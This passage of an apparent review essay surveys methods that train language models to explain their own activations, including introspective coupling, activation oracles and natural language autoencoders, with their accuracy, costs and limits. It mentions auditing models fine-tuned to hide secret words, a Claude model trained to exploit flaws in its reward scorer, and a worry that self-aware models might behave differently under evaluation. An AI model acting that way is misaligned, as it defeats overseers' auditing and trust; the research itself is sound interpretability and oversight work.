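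In the model that shows coupling, the effects on answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89 across layers and token positions, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 in the original model. The same places in the network therefore matter for both outputs, especially in the model that shows coupling. This doesn't prove that one computation produces both outputs, because two separate computations could read the same activation. But the overlap is unlikely to come only from the shared text, because the correlations were much lower in the other two models.

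A second version of the test measured the effect on the answer without the hint, which the explanation also has to state. The evidence was less consistent than in the first test. Patches from a "would change" question into a "would not change" question moved answers and explanations together, but patches in the other direction did not. The effects were also smaller, at most about 0.2 compared with 0.4 in the first test. The setup is noisier because the two prompts no longer share the patched tokens, but the researchers cannot explain why the two directions differ.

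### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on the training labels staying mostly correct for the model as it changes. They test this in three ways on the hint task.

The first is to vary λ. Self overtook Orig once λ reached about 0.005, a two-hundredth of the usual value, and stayed ahead at higher values. The model's behaviour became much more similar to the original's at about the same value. This fits the proposal but doesn't show whether the model has to stay close to its original behaviour or to the labels, since the labels describe that behaviour.

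To separate the two, the researchers regenerated the labels at every training step. A fraction ν of the labels described the model's current behaviour correctly, and the rest were random wrong answers. Self was clearly higher than Orig when ν was 0.7 or more, but both scores collapsed when it was 0.6 or less. The similarity between the model's current and original behaviour stayed at about 50% throughout, so it could not have caused the difference.

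This experiment is good evidence that training tolerates a lot of random error. It is weaker evidence about old labels, because most of the labels at ν = 0.7 are new and correct. The threshold also depends on the training settings. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, was five times its usual value because even very noisy labels did little damage at the usual rate.

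The third test replaced Qwen's labels with labels that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while still regularising Qwen's answers towards those of the original Qwen. The two models' correct explanations agree on only 53% of questions. Even with Llama's labels alone, Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than that of either original model, but its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

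That 69% is still notable, since only about half of the labels would have been correct for the original Qwen. Qwen apparently learned from Llama's labels what kind of answer the question requires, and supplied much of the content itself. Labels could therefore be reused when generating new ones is expensive, though the resulting explanations would be considerably less accurate. The result also complicates the 0.7 threshold, because labels with only 53% agreement still produced coupling at the usual learning rate.

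The clearest evidence against the proposal comes from varying the learning rate. At higher rates, the model moved further from its original behaviour, so the old labels fitted it less well. Under the proposal, coupling should then have weakened or disappeared. Instead, Orig fell faster than Self, and the gap between them, which was absent at the lowest rate, widened. Some of the widening is expected, because more drift produces more questions on which the two scores can differ. But that doesn't explain why the explanations continued to match the current behaviour better than the original.

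The gap between Self and Orig also depends on the training method. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, Self was no higher than Orig at ranks up to 80. The gap appeared at rank 96 and grew up to rank 256, the highest tested. Behaviour drifted at every rank, so a lack of drift doesn't explain why there was no gap at lower ranks. This matters in practice because many projects use low ranks to save memory, and Karvonen and colleagues used rank 64.

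Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. The abstract of *Introspective Coupling* on the ICML website says that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar to the model's behaviour. The full paper's abstract leaves out "only", and that wording fits the learning-rate results better.

### Learning new behaviour at the same time

Developers would probably mix explanation training with other training that changes the model in ways the labels don't cover. An earlier experiment in *Looking Inward* suggested that explanations might follow such changes. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without further training in self-prediction. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.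 The result was similar for GPT-4 but weaker for GPT-3.5.

Guo and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which the model learned behaviour it could not have had before. They made up multiple-choice questions about nonexistent science, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". Qwen learned the answers to these questions during training, but received explanation labels only for the ordinary exam questions. It then correctly explained the effect of hints on the nonsense questions in 90.5% of cases. A model that had the same explanation training but never saw the nonsense questions explained the first model's behaviour only at chance level.

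Explanation accuracy was 79.8% on nonsense questions that were not in the training data. These questions have no right answer, so without a hint the model's choices are spread almost evenly over the four letters, and a hint matches the model's own choice about a quarter of the time. To explain itself correctly, the model needs to know which arbitrary letter it would pick without the hint, which is hard to guess from the outside. It doesn't need to judge whether a hint is persuasive, because it always follows the hint on these questions. This result is good evidence that the model can report the answer it would give without a hint, but it gives little evidence about whether the model can recognise an influence that varies from case to case.

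Four further tests used more realistic data. Two combined the hint task with real chatbot conversations or with unusually warm and empathetic replies, which tend to make models more sycophantic. The other two combined the refusal task with general web text or with blunt refusals of harmful requests. In all four, the model's behaviour shifted, and its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the original. The model also explained its own behaviour better than a model without the additional training could explain it, so its success didn't come only from behaviour that had stayed the same.

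The two combined models tested for general ability lost little on most benchmarks. But the one trained on refusals and web text dropped from 87.3% to 82.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and by 6.7 points on a test of truthfulness.

The explanation training ran alongside the other training in all of these tests, so they don't show what would happen if a customer fine-tuned a finished model months later. The GPT-4o experiment is closer to that situation, and its accuracy was low.

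Developers could instead train explanations last and keep the model's other behaviour fixed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this by adding a KL penalty on ordinary chat data while training Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of edits to its prompts. The model's general behaviour barely changed. Its divergence from the original was 0.03, roughly what storing the weights at lower precision would cause. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions, however, so drift probably wasn't limiting their accuracy. The method is still useful for deployment because a developer can add explanations to a finished model without generating new labels or much changing its other behaviour.

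### What a single cue leaves out

Each model in *Introspective Coupling* is trained and tested on a single task with a known cue and a fixed form of question. The results don't show whether a model trained on hints could report the effect of a user's role, or find the influential part of a prompt by itself. The paper's limitations appendix lists transfer between domains and more varied questions as future work.

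The training data also need enough examples of the model behaving differently with and without the cue. Refusal training makes models refuse most harmful requests whatever the user's role, so the correct explanation is nearly always that removing the role would change nothing. Cases where removing it would turn an answer into a refusal were so rare that the model never learned to predict them. An unusual failure that a developer is looking for may also be too rare to produce enough labels.

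All of this evidence concerns how the input influences an answer. A model can handle such questions by computing its current answer and reporting it. Describing features is less simple, because the explainer receives a direction from the original model and has to describe the texts that activate it in that model. If training changes what the direction represents in the explainer, a description that follows the change would be wrong about the original model. Guo and colleagues do not test feature descriptions or predictions about patched activations.

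Coupling can be a disadvantage, even for hints, when the target is a frozen model. In the president example, the explanation that is right about the trained copy is wrong about the original. A developer who deploys the trained model wants a high Self score, but someone who uses a trained copy to study the original, as Li and colleagues do, wants a high Orig score.

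## Explainers trained on other signals

Training on tool results limits an explainer to questions that some tool can answer. No tool returns the correct answer to "What tone is the assistant taking?" or "Is the model keeping something from the user?" Researchers who want to ask such questions about activations need training answers from another source, and the source they choose affects what the explainer can learn and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

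### Answers known from the text

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains an explainer on questions whose answers follow from the target's instructions. The researchers generated conversations in which the assistant had an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and collected the target's activations. The explainer receives these activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", but not the conversation.

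Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded this to about a million training examples of three kinds:

- questions about the assistant's instructions, taken from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true
- predictions of up to 20 tokens that come before or after the tokens that produced the activations

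The prediction task needs no annotator, because any text supplies its own answers. An oracle inserts a vector *v* by adding it to its own residual stream *h* after the second layer:

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The added vector always has the same length as the activation it modifies, which removes the need to search for the right scale, the main practical problem with untrained models. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU-hours.

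The final mixture contains no tool results. The researchers tried adding descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, but the results were mixed and they left the task out.

Their best-known test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The researchers prompted each copy to reveal its word, which it didn't do, and gave the oracle the activations from that prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique. The prompt didn't contain the word, so the oracle could not have found it by recovering the prompt. The oracle had also never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%, on a test in which Llama-3.3-70B secretly followed encoded instructions.

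An auditor who doesn't know the secret word would still get a wrong answer about four times out of five. Agreement between repeated answers helps identify the right ones. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) gave an oracle a single activation on a version of this test, and 46.6% of its answers were correct. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

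Karvonen and colleagues also built a version of Millicent Li and colleagues' test, using biographies of 100 invented people. The prompts gave only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle came from the model before it was fine-tuned on the biographies, so it had never learned them. On questions such as the person's favourite food, accuracy for the open-weight models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it. The oracles therefore read some information that was in neither the prompt nor their own weights. But the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what those models had learned.

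### Guesses, vague answers and recovered text

Bauer and colleagues think that LatentQA's questions encourage oracles to guess. If the activations don't contain a detail of the instruction, an explainer can only learn to produce the recorded answer by guessing. So they built a new dataset from the target model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The correct answer comes from what the target wrote in the second part.

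This is meant to prevent text inversion, a problem Millicent Li and colleagues had found, in which an explainer reconstructs the input and answers from that reconstruction. How much the new dataset reduces the problem is limited by how well Sonnet can judge what a reader could infer from the first part.

On AObench, a benchmark that Bauer and colleagues created, the new dataset raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The full set of changes raised it to 0.435. These changes include inserting activations from five layers instead of one, using text the target model wrote instead of web text, and making the inserted vectors stronger. The researchers describe the gain in capability as marginal. The larger practical improvement is that the oracles give more specific answers and hallucinate less, though still frequently.

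An oracle may also have useful information that its answers don't show. On a test of detecting sycophancy, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but the AUROC computed from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" was 0.83. The same oracle was also asked to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored only 1.26 out of 5 when given the last activation alone. With activations from the last 50 tokens it scored 2.10, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when asked the same question with the full text. This is some evidence against pure text inversion, though the oracle also had training that the ordinary Qwen lacked.

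### Behaviour predicted from a list of concepts

Vincent Huang, Dami Choi and colleagues introduced predictive concept decoders in December 2025. Their system passes the target model's activations through a sparse set of learned concepts and learns to predict the target's behaviour from those concepts, so the correct answers in training come from what the target does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the sparse set as a bottleneck that grounds the answers in the target's mechanism.

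The bottleneck lets a reader see which concepts were active when the system made a prediction, whereas an activation oracle gives only its answer. If the system predicts that the target will treat the user as a doctor, the reader can check whether any medical concept was active. However, someone still has to work out what each concept means, which is as hard as labelling features. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the target used the same concepts, because information that played no part in causing a behaviour can often still predict it.

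### Descriptions that a second model turns back into activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a method whose main training stage needs no recorded answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the target:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of a word's embedding and writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
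2. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads the description and returns a vector R(*z*).
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared distance between the two vectors.

*L* = average of ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the distance is smaller. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

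FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on text summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. This stage alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept the verbaliser close to this style.

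An advantage of this method is that researchers don't have to think of the right question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

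However, the method requires a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, about 576 GPU-hours, while the oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours on the newer H200. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalisers make false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", which stays roughly flat during training. The false claims are often close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring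 themes in the descriptions and don't rely on individual details.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) finds that unsupported details increase during standard training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate. Chen tested Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Claude, and the two works score the descriptions differently. The flat rate may therefore not hold for models other than Claude.

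These measurements cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. They don't show how often claims about the target's beliefs or plans are false.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. For example, if the verbaliser always wrote "a recipe for soup" for activations about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to return the right vector for that phrase.

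*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by another group that supports this argument. The researchers started training with a verbaliser that made implausible claims. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the standard NLA's 0.70, although a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA. The judge's reliability is unknown, so both percentages are uncertain. But if the judge was even roughly right about the difference, reconstruction hardly penalises implausible claims.

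Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the descriptions are not a purely arbitrary code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its passages or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the words. The paraphrasing test gives little evidence about accuracy, though, because a paraphrase of a false claim is still false. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims were true.

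They also tested a description by intervening on the target model. After the first line of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. Šekrst and Geld accept that such an experiment shows a causal connection to the output, but they object that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction. If so, the experiment does not show whether the original state was a plan, a belief or something else.

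### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

Chen's Flow-NLA has the reconstructor model the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, instead of predicting a single activation. Suppose an activation were a single number. One description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 half the time and otherwise −1.41 or 1.41 equally often. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions get the same ordinary reward despite their different meanings. According to Chen, modeling the whole distribution keeps the gains in usefulness and limits the growth of unsupported details and poor writing.

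Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reward true claims directly. They use Qwen3-8B and give the verbaliser its activations from 28 layers, plus a summary of its activations at earlier positions. At the end of training, a judge model also compares the description with the text and with several continuations that the target model might write. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate.

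When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims but became vague. For an announcement about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout gave a true but uninformative description of an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Applying the reward only in a short final phase avoided most of the vagueness. Neither version gives direct evidence about claims the judge can't check, such as what the target intends.

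Bazzani and Mossing also asked whether descriptions reveal more than the model can report from the text. They had Qwen3-8B infer a blog author's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the NLA's descriptions than with the documents. The documents did contain more of this information than Qwen reported, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate when reading them. The verbaliser may have learned to name such properties from its training on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

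All the tests improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. Later, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a maths answer. Information that helps an auditor may do little to help rebuild the vector. The researchers also found that a reconstructor can reach an FVE of 0.64 from the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, so copying the text is a fairly good way to support reconstruction.

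One of their tests closely resembles Li and colleagues' hint task. Qwen answers a multiple-choice question in which a wrong option is marked, and a judge uses the NLA's description to decide whether the mark caused the error. Neither the design changes nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved the results. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

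### Comparisons between the methods

In the CHIVE experiments, activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoder features did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits. Further checks by Karvonen and colleagues make it less likely that this was because Opus used the tools badly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. With Opus, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 regardless of how many tool calls or token positions it could use.

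The researchers think oracles do well on hidden words because fine-tuning adds a concept that stands out when it is absent from the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause is usually already in the prompt.

They also question how much NLAs help people find new hypotheses. Given only a description of the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 guessed the causes in four of the NLA case studies, including the replies in Russian. In each case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The NLA's evidence can still be useful, since an auditor has to choose between several plausible guesses.

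Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA training with token prediction as preparation for an activation oracle. Both produced better oracles than no preparation, but token prediction was often just as good and took less compute. Rephrasing a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. A question can suggest a plausible answer whether or not the activation supports it, while an NLA receives no such cue.

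NLAs did better in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses. Auditing agents with an NLA could find this motive without searching the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents. The NLA started from a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the flaws.

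*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The NLA recovered the hidden word for most of the models fine-tuned to keep a word secret. It was worse than the best specialised methods at detecting models that had learned harmful behaviour, but better than a baseline that didn't use the model's internals.

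None of these comparisons includes predictive concept decoders or explainers trained on tool results. Pepper and colleagues used the oracles' fine-tuning recipe but not their training data. It is therefore unclear whether an oracle or an NLA would describe Li and colleagues' held-out features better than their explainer does, or whether an oracle could predict patching results as well as their explainer does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training one model on several of these tasks, including predicting patching results, but have not tried it.

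Tool results have the clearest advantage when someone doubts an answer. If an explainer predicts that a patch will change the output to "Italy", running the target once with the patch shows whether the prediction is right, but no single experiment can show whether the target "suspects that this is a test".

| Source of the right answer | Questions allowed | Main failure | Can rerunning a tool check the answer? |
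|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results (Li and colleagues) | Those the tool can answer | Repeats the tool's errors, or answers from the prompt without using the vector | Yes, although a feature label can itself be wrong |
| Facts known from the text (LatentQA, activation oracles) | Any question in plain language | Confident guesses and answers from recovered text | Sometimes; facts about the text are easy to check, but claims about internal states usually are not |
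| The target's behaviour (predictive concept decoders) | Questions about what the target does | May predict behaviour from concepts the target didn't use | Yes for the behaviour, by running the target, but not for the reason |
| Reconstruction of the activation (NLAs) | None; the model writes an open description | False details that still allow a good reconstruction | Only in part; reconstruction doesn't test truth, and steering tests only some claims |

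## Using trained explainers together with the tools they imitate

An explainer trained on tool results answers questions that a tool could also answer, so a user can treat its answers as proposals and check the important ones with the tool. Li and colleagues have something like this in mind when they call trained explanations a "scalable complement" to existing methods. Whether the combination saves any work depends on how much effort it takes to query the explainer and to check its answers.

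### A check for each kind of answer

| Explainer's answer | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| This direction is active on city names | Write new texts about cities and measure the direction's activity on them | Other kinds of text that also activate it |
| This patch changes the output to "Italy" | Run the target with the patch | The effect of several patches at once |
| Removing the hint changes the answer to A | Delete the hint and run the target again | A second cue that points to the same answer |

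Running a patch or a deletion shows whether the explainer's prediction was right, but a feature description can be partly right. To test a description, Pepper and colleagues have the target model write ten very short conversations that fit it, and count how many activate the feature. A conversation counts if the feature is active on any token, however weakly. This test doesn't detect when a description is too narrow, so a careful user would also test texts that fall just outside it. If a feature labelled "city names" is also active on the names of rivers and mountains, the label should probably be "place names".

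### What asking and checking cost

Trained explainers can save a lot of work on feature descriptions. For each feature, the labelling tool has to search through text and call a model several times, while the explainer reads one vector and writes a few words. Li and colleagues call labelling expensive but give no figure. Pepper and colleagues estimate that the 8B model took about 12 GPU-hours to write 3.2 million short descriptions. At that rate, describing each of the roughly four million features in the Llama Scope dictionaries once would take about 16 GPU-hours. Testing every description on ten new texts would take at least ten times as long, because the model has to write each text and then read it. A user would probably test a random sample, plus any description that a decision depends on.

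Li and colleagues do not report compute use for patches and deletions, but the steps involved allow a rough comparison. To carry out a patch, the target reads a short prompt once and produces one token. To predict the result, an explainer of the same size reads the same prompt inside a longer question and writes a whole sentence, so it should use at least as much compute. Both methods require the replacement activation, and anyone who can read activations can usually overwrite them too. The same reasoning applies to deleting a hint, which takes one more run on a slightly shorter text.

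A trained explainer could still save compute or time in other ways. It could be much smaller than the target model, although Li and colleagues tested only explainers of the same size or larger. It could also replace a measurement that takes many runs. In the CHIVE experiments, measuring the effect of one edit required sampling dozens of long responses, while a trained model gave a yes-or-no prediction in one short answer. Finally, it could save time for people who don't know how to run the tool.

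### Screening ten thousand sites

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 10,000 places in a network affect an output when patched. Assume that 5% do, and that the explainer is right 80% of the time both for those places and for the rest.

| | Flagged by the explainer | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Doesn't matter | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |

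The researcher patches the 2,300 flagged sites, finds 400 that matter and misses 100. This takes 7,700 fewer patches than testing every site, but it also takes 10,000 questions to the explainer. If a question uses as much compute as a patch, the total is equivalent to 12,300 patches, which is more than the 10,000 needed to test every site and miss nothing. Screening saves compute only if a question uses less than 77% as much compute as a patch.

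Producing the training data also takes compute. Li and colleagues' explainers for Llama learned from 13,454 patching results. Even if questioning the explainers took no compute, they would have to be used on about 17,500 sites to save as many patches as their training data required. This estimate leaves out the compute used for the training itself.

The explainer is right 80% of the time, but only 17% of the sites it flags matter. This share, the precision, depends on the proportion *p* of sites that matter:

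precision = 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*))

| Share of sites that matter | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

Li and colleagues balanced their patching data because most patches leave the output unchanged. Their test scores therefore apply to conditions like those in the first row, while a researcher screening a whole network would be closer to the third or fourth. An explainer trained on balanced data has also learned a base rate of about 50% for changes. If its probabilities were accurate on those data, the researcher could adjust them for a network where 5% of patches change the output by multiplying the odds of a change by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. An 80% probability (odds of 4 to 1) would become odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%. The correction is approximate because the balancing also changed which locations appear in the data.

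Patching the flagged sites reveals the false alarms but not the 100 missed sites. *AtP* (2024) describes a way to estimate how much a different screening method missed, by patching random subsets of the sites it ruled out. In the example, 1.3% of the unflagged sites matter, so patching 300 of them at random would find about four that matter. The chance of finding none would be about 2%.

The screening method in that work is a variant of attribution patching, which needs no trained explainer. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation *a* with *a′* from the slope of the output score *F*:

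effect ≈ (*a′* − *a*) · ∂*F*/∂*a*

If a neuron's value would go from 2 to 5 and the slope is −0.4, the estimated effect is −1.2. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every site. The estimate can be far off if the slope changes between 2 and 5, so *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) adds 256 real patches per layer. The method uses some of these on a sample that includes both small and large estimates, and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the rest on the sites with the largest estimated effects. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than patching only the sites with the largest estimates for the same amount of time.

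The sample has to be representative. When the researchers took the correction from the largest estimates instead, the error increased in eight of nine settings. A trained explainer may well have the same problem, so its error rate on flagged sites is a poor guide to its error rate elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how long ordinary patching takes. On one task, 2,416 patches of single neurons in Gemma-2-9B took 16.4 seconds per layer, and on another, 5,664 took 21.8 seconds. At these rates, 10,000 patches would take roughly 40 to 70 seconds. For one short prompt and a model of this size, a researcher might as well run all the patches. One advantage of an explainer over attribution patching is that it names the new output. Attribution patching only estimates the change in a score that someone has to choose beforehand, such as the difference between "France" and "Italy".

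### Errors that checking leaves in place

Checking an explanation with the tool that the explainer imitates won't reveal mistakes that the two share. If a user tests a feature description by running the labelling tool again, the tool may produce the same wrong label that the explainer learned from. Measuring the feature's activity avoids this problem. Patching has no such independent test, because the patch is itself the tool that the explainer imitates. If a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network hides an activation's effect, the patch will leave the output unchanged and the explainer will predict "unchanged".

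Checking also covers only the questions someone asks. Pepper and colleagues warn that confirming labels against activity doesn't guarantee that the labelled features include everything relevant to safety. An auditor could verify a thousand descriptions and never examine the feature behind a dangerous behaviour. Some questions, such as whether the model was trying to mislead the user, have no matching tool to check the answer against.

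Pepper and colleagues suggest rewarding a model during training when its description of a feature passes a test. This could reduce inherited errors, because the reward would depend on the feature itself rather than on a label. But it would make the test less useful as evidence. For example, a model rewarded for descriptions that reliably activate a feature could learn to write very narrow ones. The developer would need a second test that wasn't used in training.

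### Whether an explainer can signal doubt

Li and colleagues' patching explainers use the same fixed sentence whether they give "Italy" nearly all the probability or only slightly more than "Spain". A confidence score would help a user decide which answers to check, but the researchers don't test whether the explainers' probabilities match their accuracy. The closest evidence comes from activation oracles, which are trained on other signals.

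*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to get a confidence score from an oracle. It tests four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on target models that each hide one of 20 secret words, using 6,000 samples per method. The table gives the range over the four oracles. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers, so lower is better.

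| Source of the confidence score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the answer when choosing among the 20 words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

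The Gemma-2-9B oracle's written confidence score is useless for judging its answers, because it was "100" almost every time, although only 22% of the answers were correct. The oracle's internal probabilities were more informative, so they contain some signal of uncertainty that is missing from the written score.

Giving the oracle a list of possible answers also raised its accuracy from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%. Many of its wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the real word. This method should suit patching and hint questions, where the possible answers are usually few and known. Feature descriptions are harder, because "city names" and "names of towns" would count as different answers unless another model grouped them by meaning.

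Sampling 20 answers takes 20 times as much compute as asking once, which would make it impractical for predicting the result of a patch that takes only one run. Torrielli and colleagues found that the probability of a single answer works about as well as sampling after it is adjusted using labelled examples. Such examples are easy to get for explainers trained on tool results, because a user can run the tool on a random sample of questions and compare the results with the explainer's probabilities.

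A score of this kind would let an explainer abstain when its confidence is low, but some confident errors would remain. When the oracles chose from the list, up to one in ten of the more confident half of their answers were wrong. A confidence score also doesn't help if the answer is too vague to check. Torrielli and colleagues report that Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found this problem in about half of the free-text answers when they tested oracles on safety tasks.

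Asking an oracle how confident the target is may not add much either. In one informal test, Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her*, and it got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as low-confidence, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions worked about as well.

### Explanations inside the chat

Li argues for building explanations into the ordinary chat interface. The essay's own citation entry dates it to February 2026, so the printed 2024 must be a mistake. She notes that the main techniques behind ChatGPT were years old when it appeared, and that a general chat interface brought them to the public. She hopes interpretability could reach the public the same way. In her example, a doctor who asks about a diagnosis of acid reflux could also ask follow-up questions, correct a misunderstanding or tell the model to stop using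 some fact about the patient. An expert could ask the same model which neurons were involved.

A doctor can need to see that a separate explanation program contradicts the chatbot, even though Li worries that such contradictions would undermine trust. If the chatbot's explanation attributes a diagnosis to the symptoms, but deleting the doctor's own suggestion changes the diagnosis, then the explanation is wrong or at least badly incomplete. An interface that showed only the chatbot's explanation would hide this.

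Li and colleagues warn that more faithful explanations could lead people to rely too heavily on them for oversight, or to trust a model too much. They also worry that a model that understands itself better might be better at deception, for example by behaving differently during evaluation and after deployment. With built-in explanations, the same model would write both the answer and its explanation. They therefore say that in high-stakes settings, people must always validate explanations with more rigorous techniques. In Li's essay, the tools likewise remain a source of training answers and a way to evaluate explainers.

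A chat interface could run some of these checks itself. When an explanation names a passage of the conversation, the software could delete that passage, generate the diagnosis again and show the doctor both versions. This would take one extra response, or several if the model's answers vary from run to run. But the doctor's question, "what was this based on?", requires the model to find the right passage, and the models trained on CHIVE's investigations did worse on open questions like this than on yes-or-no claims about a particular edit.
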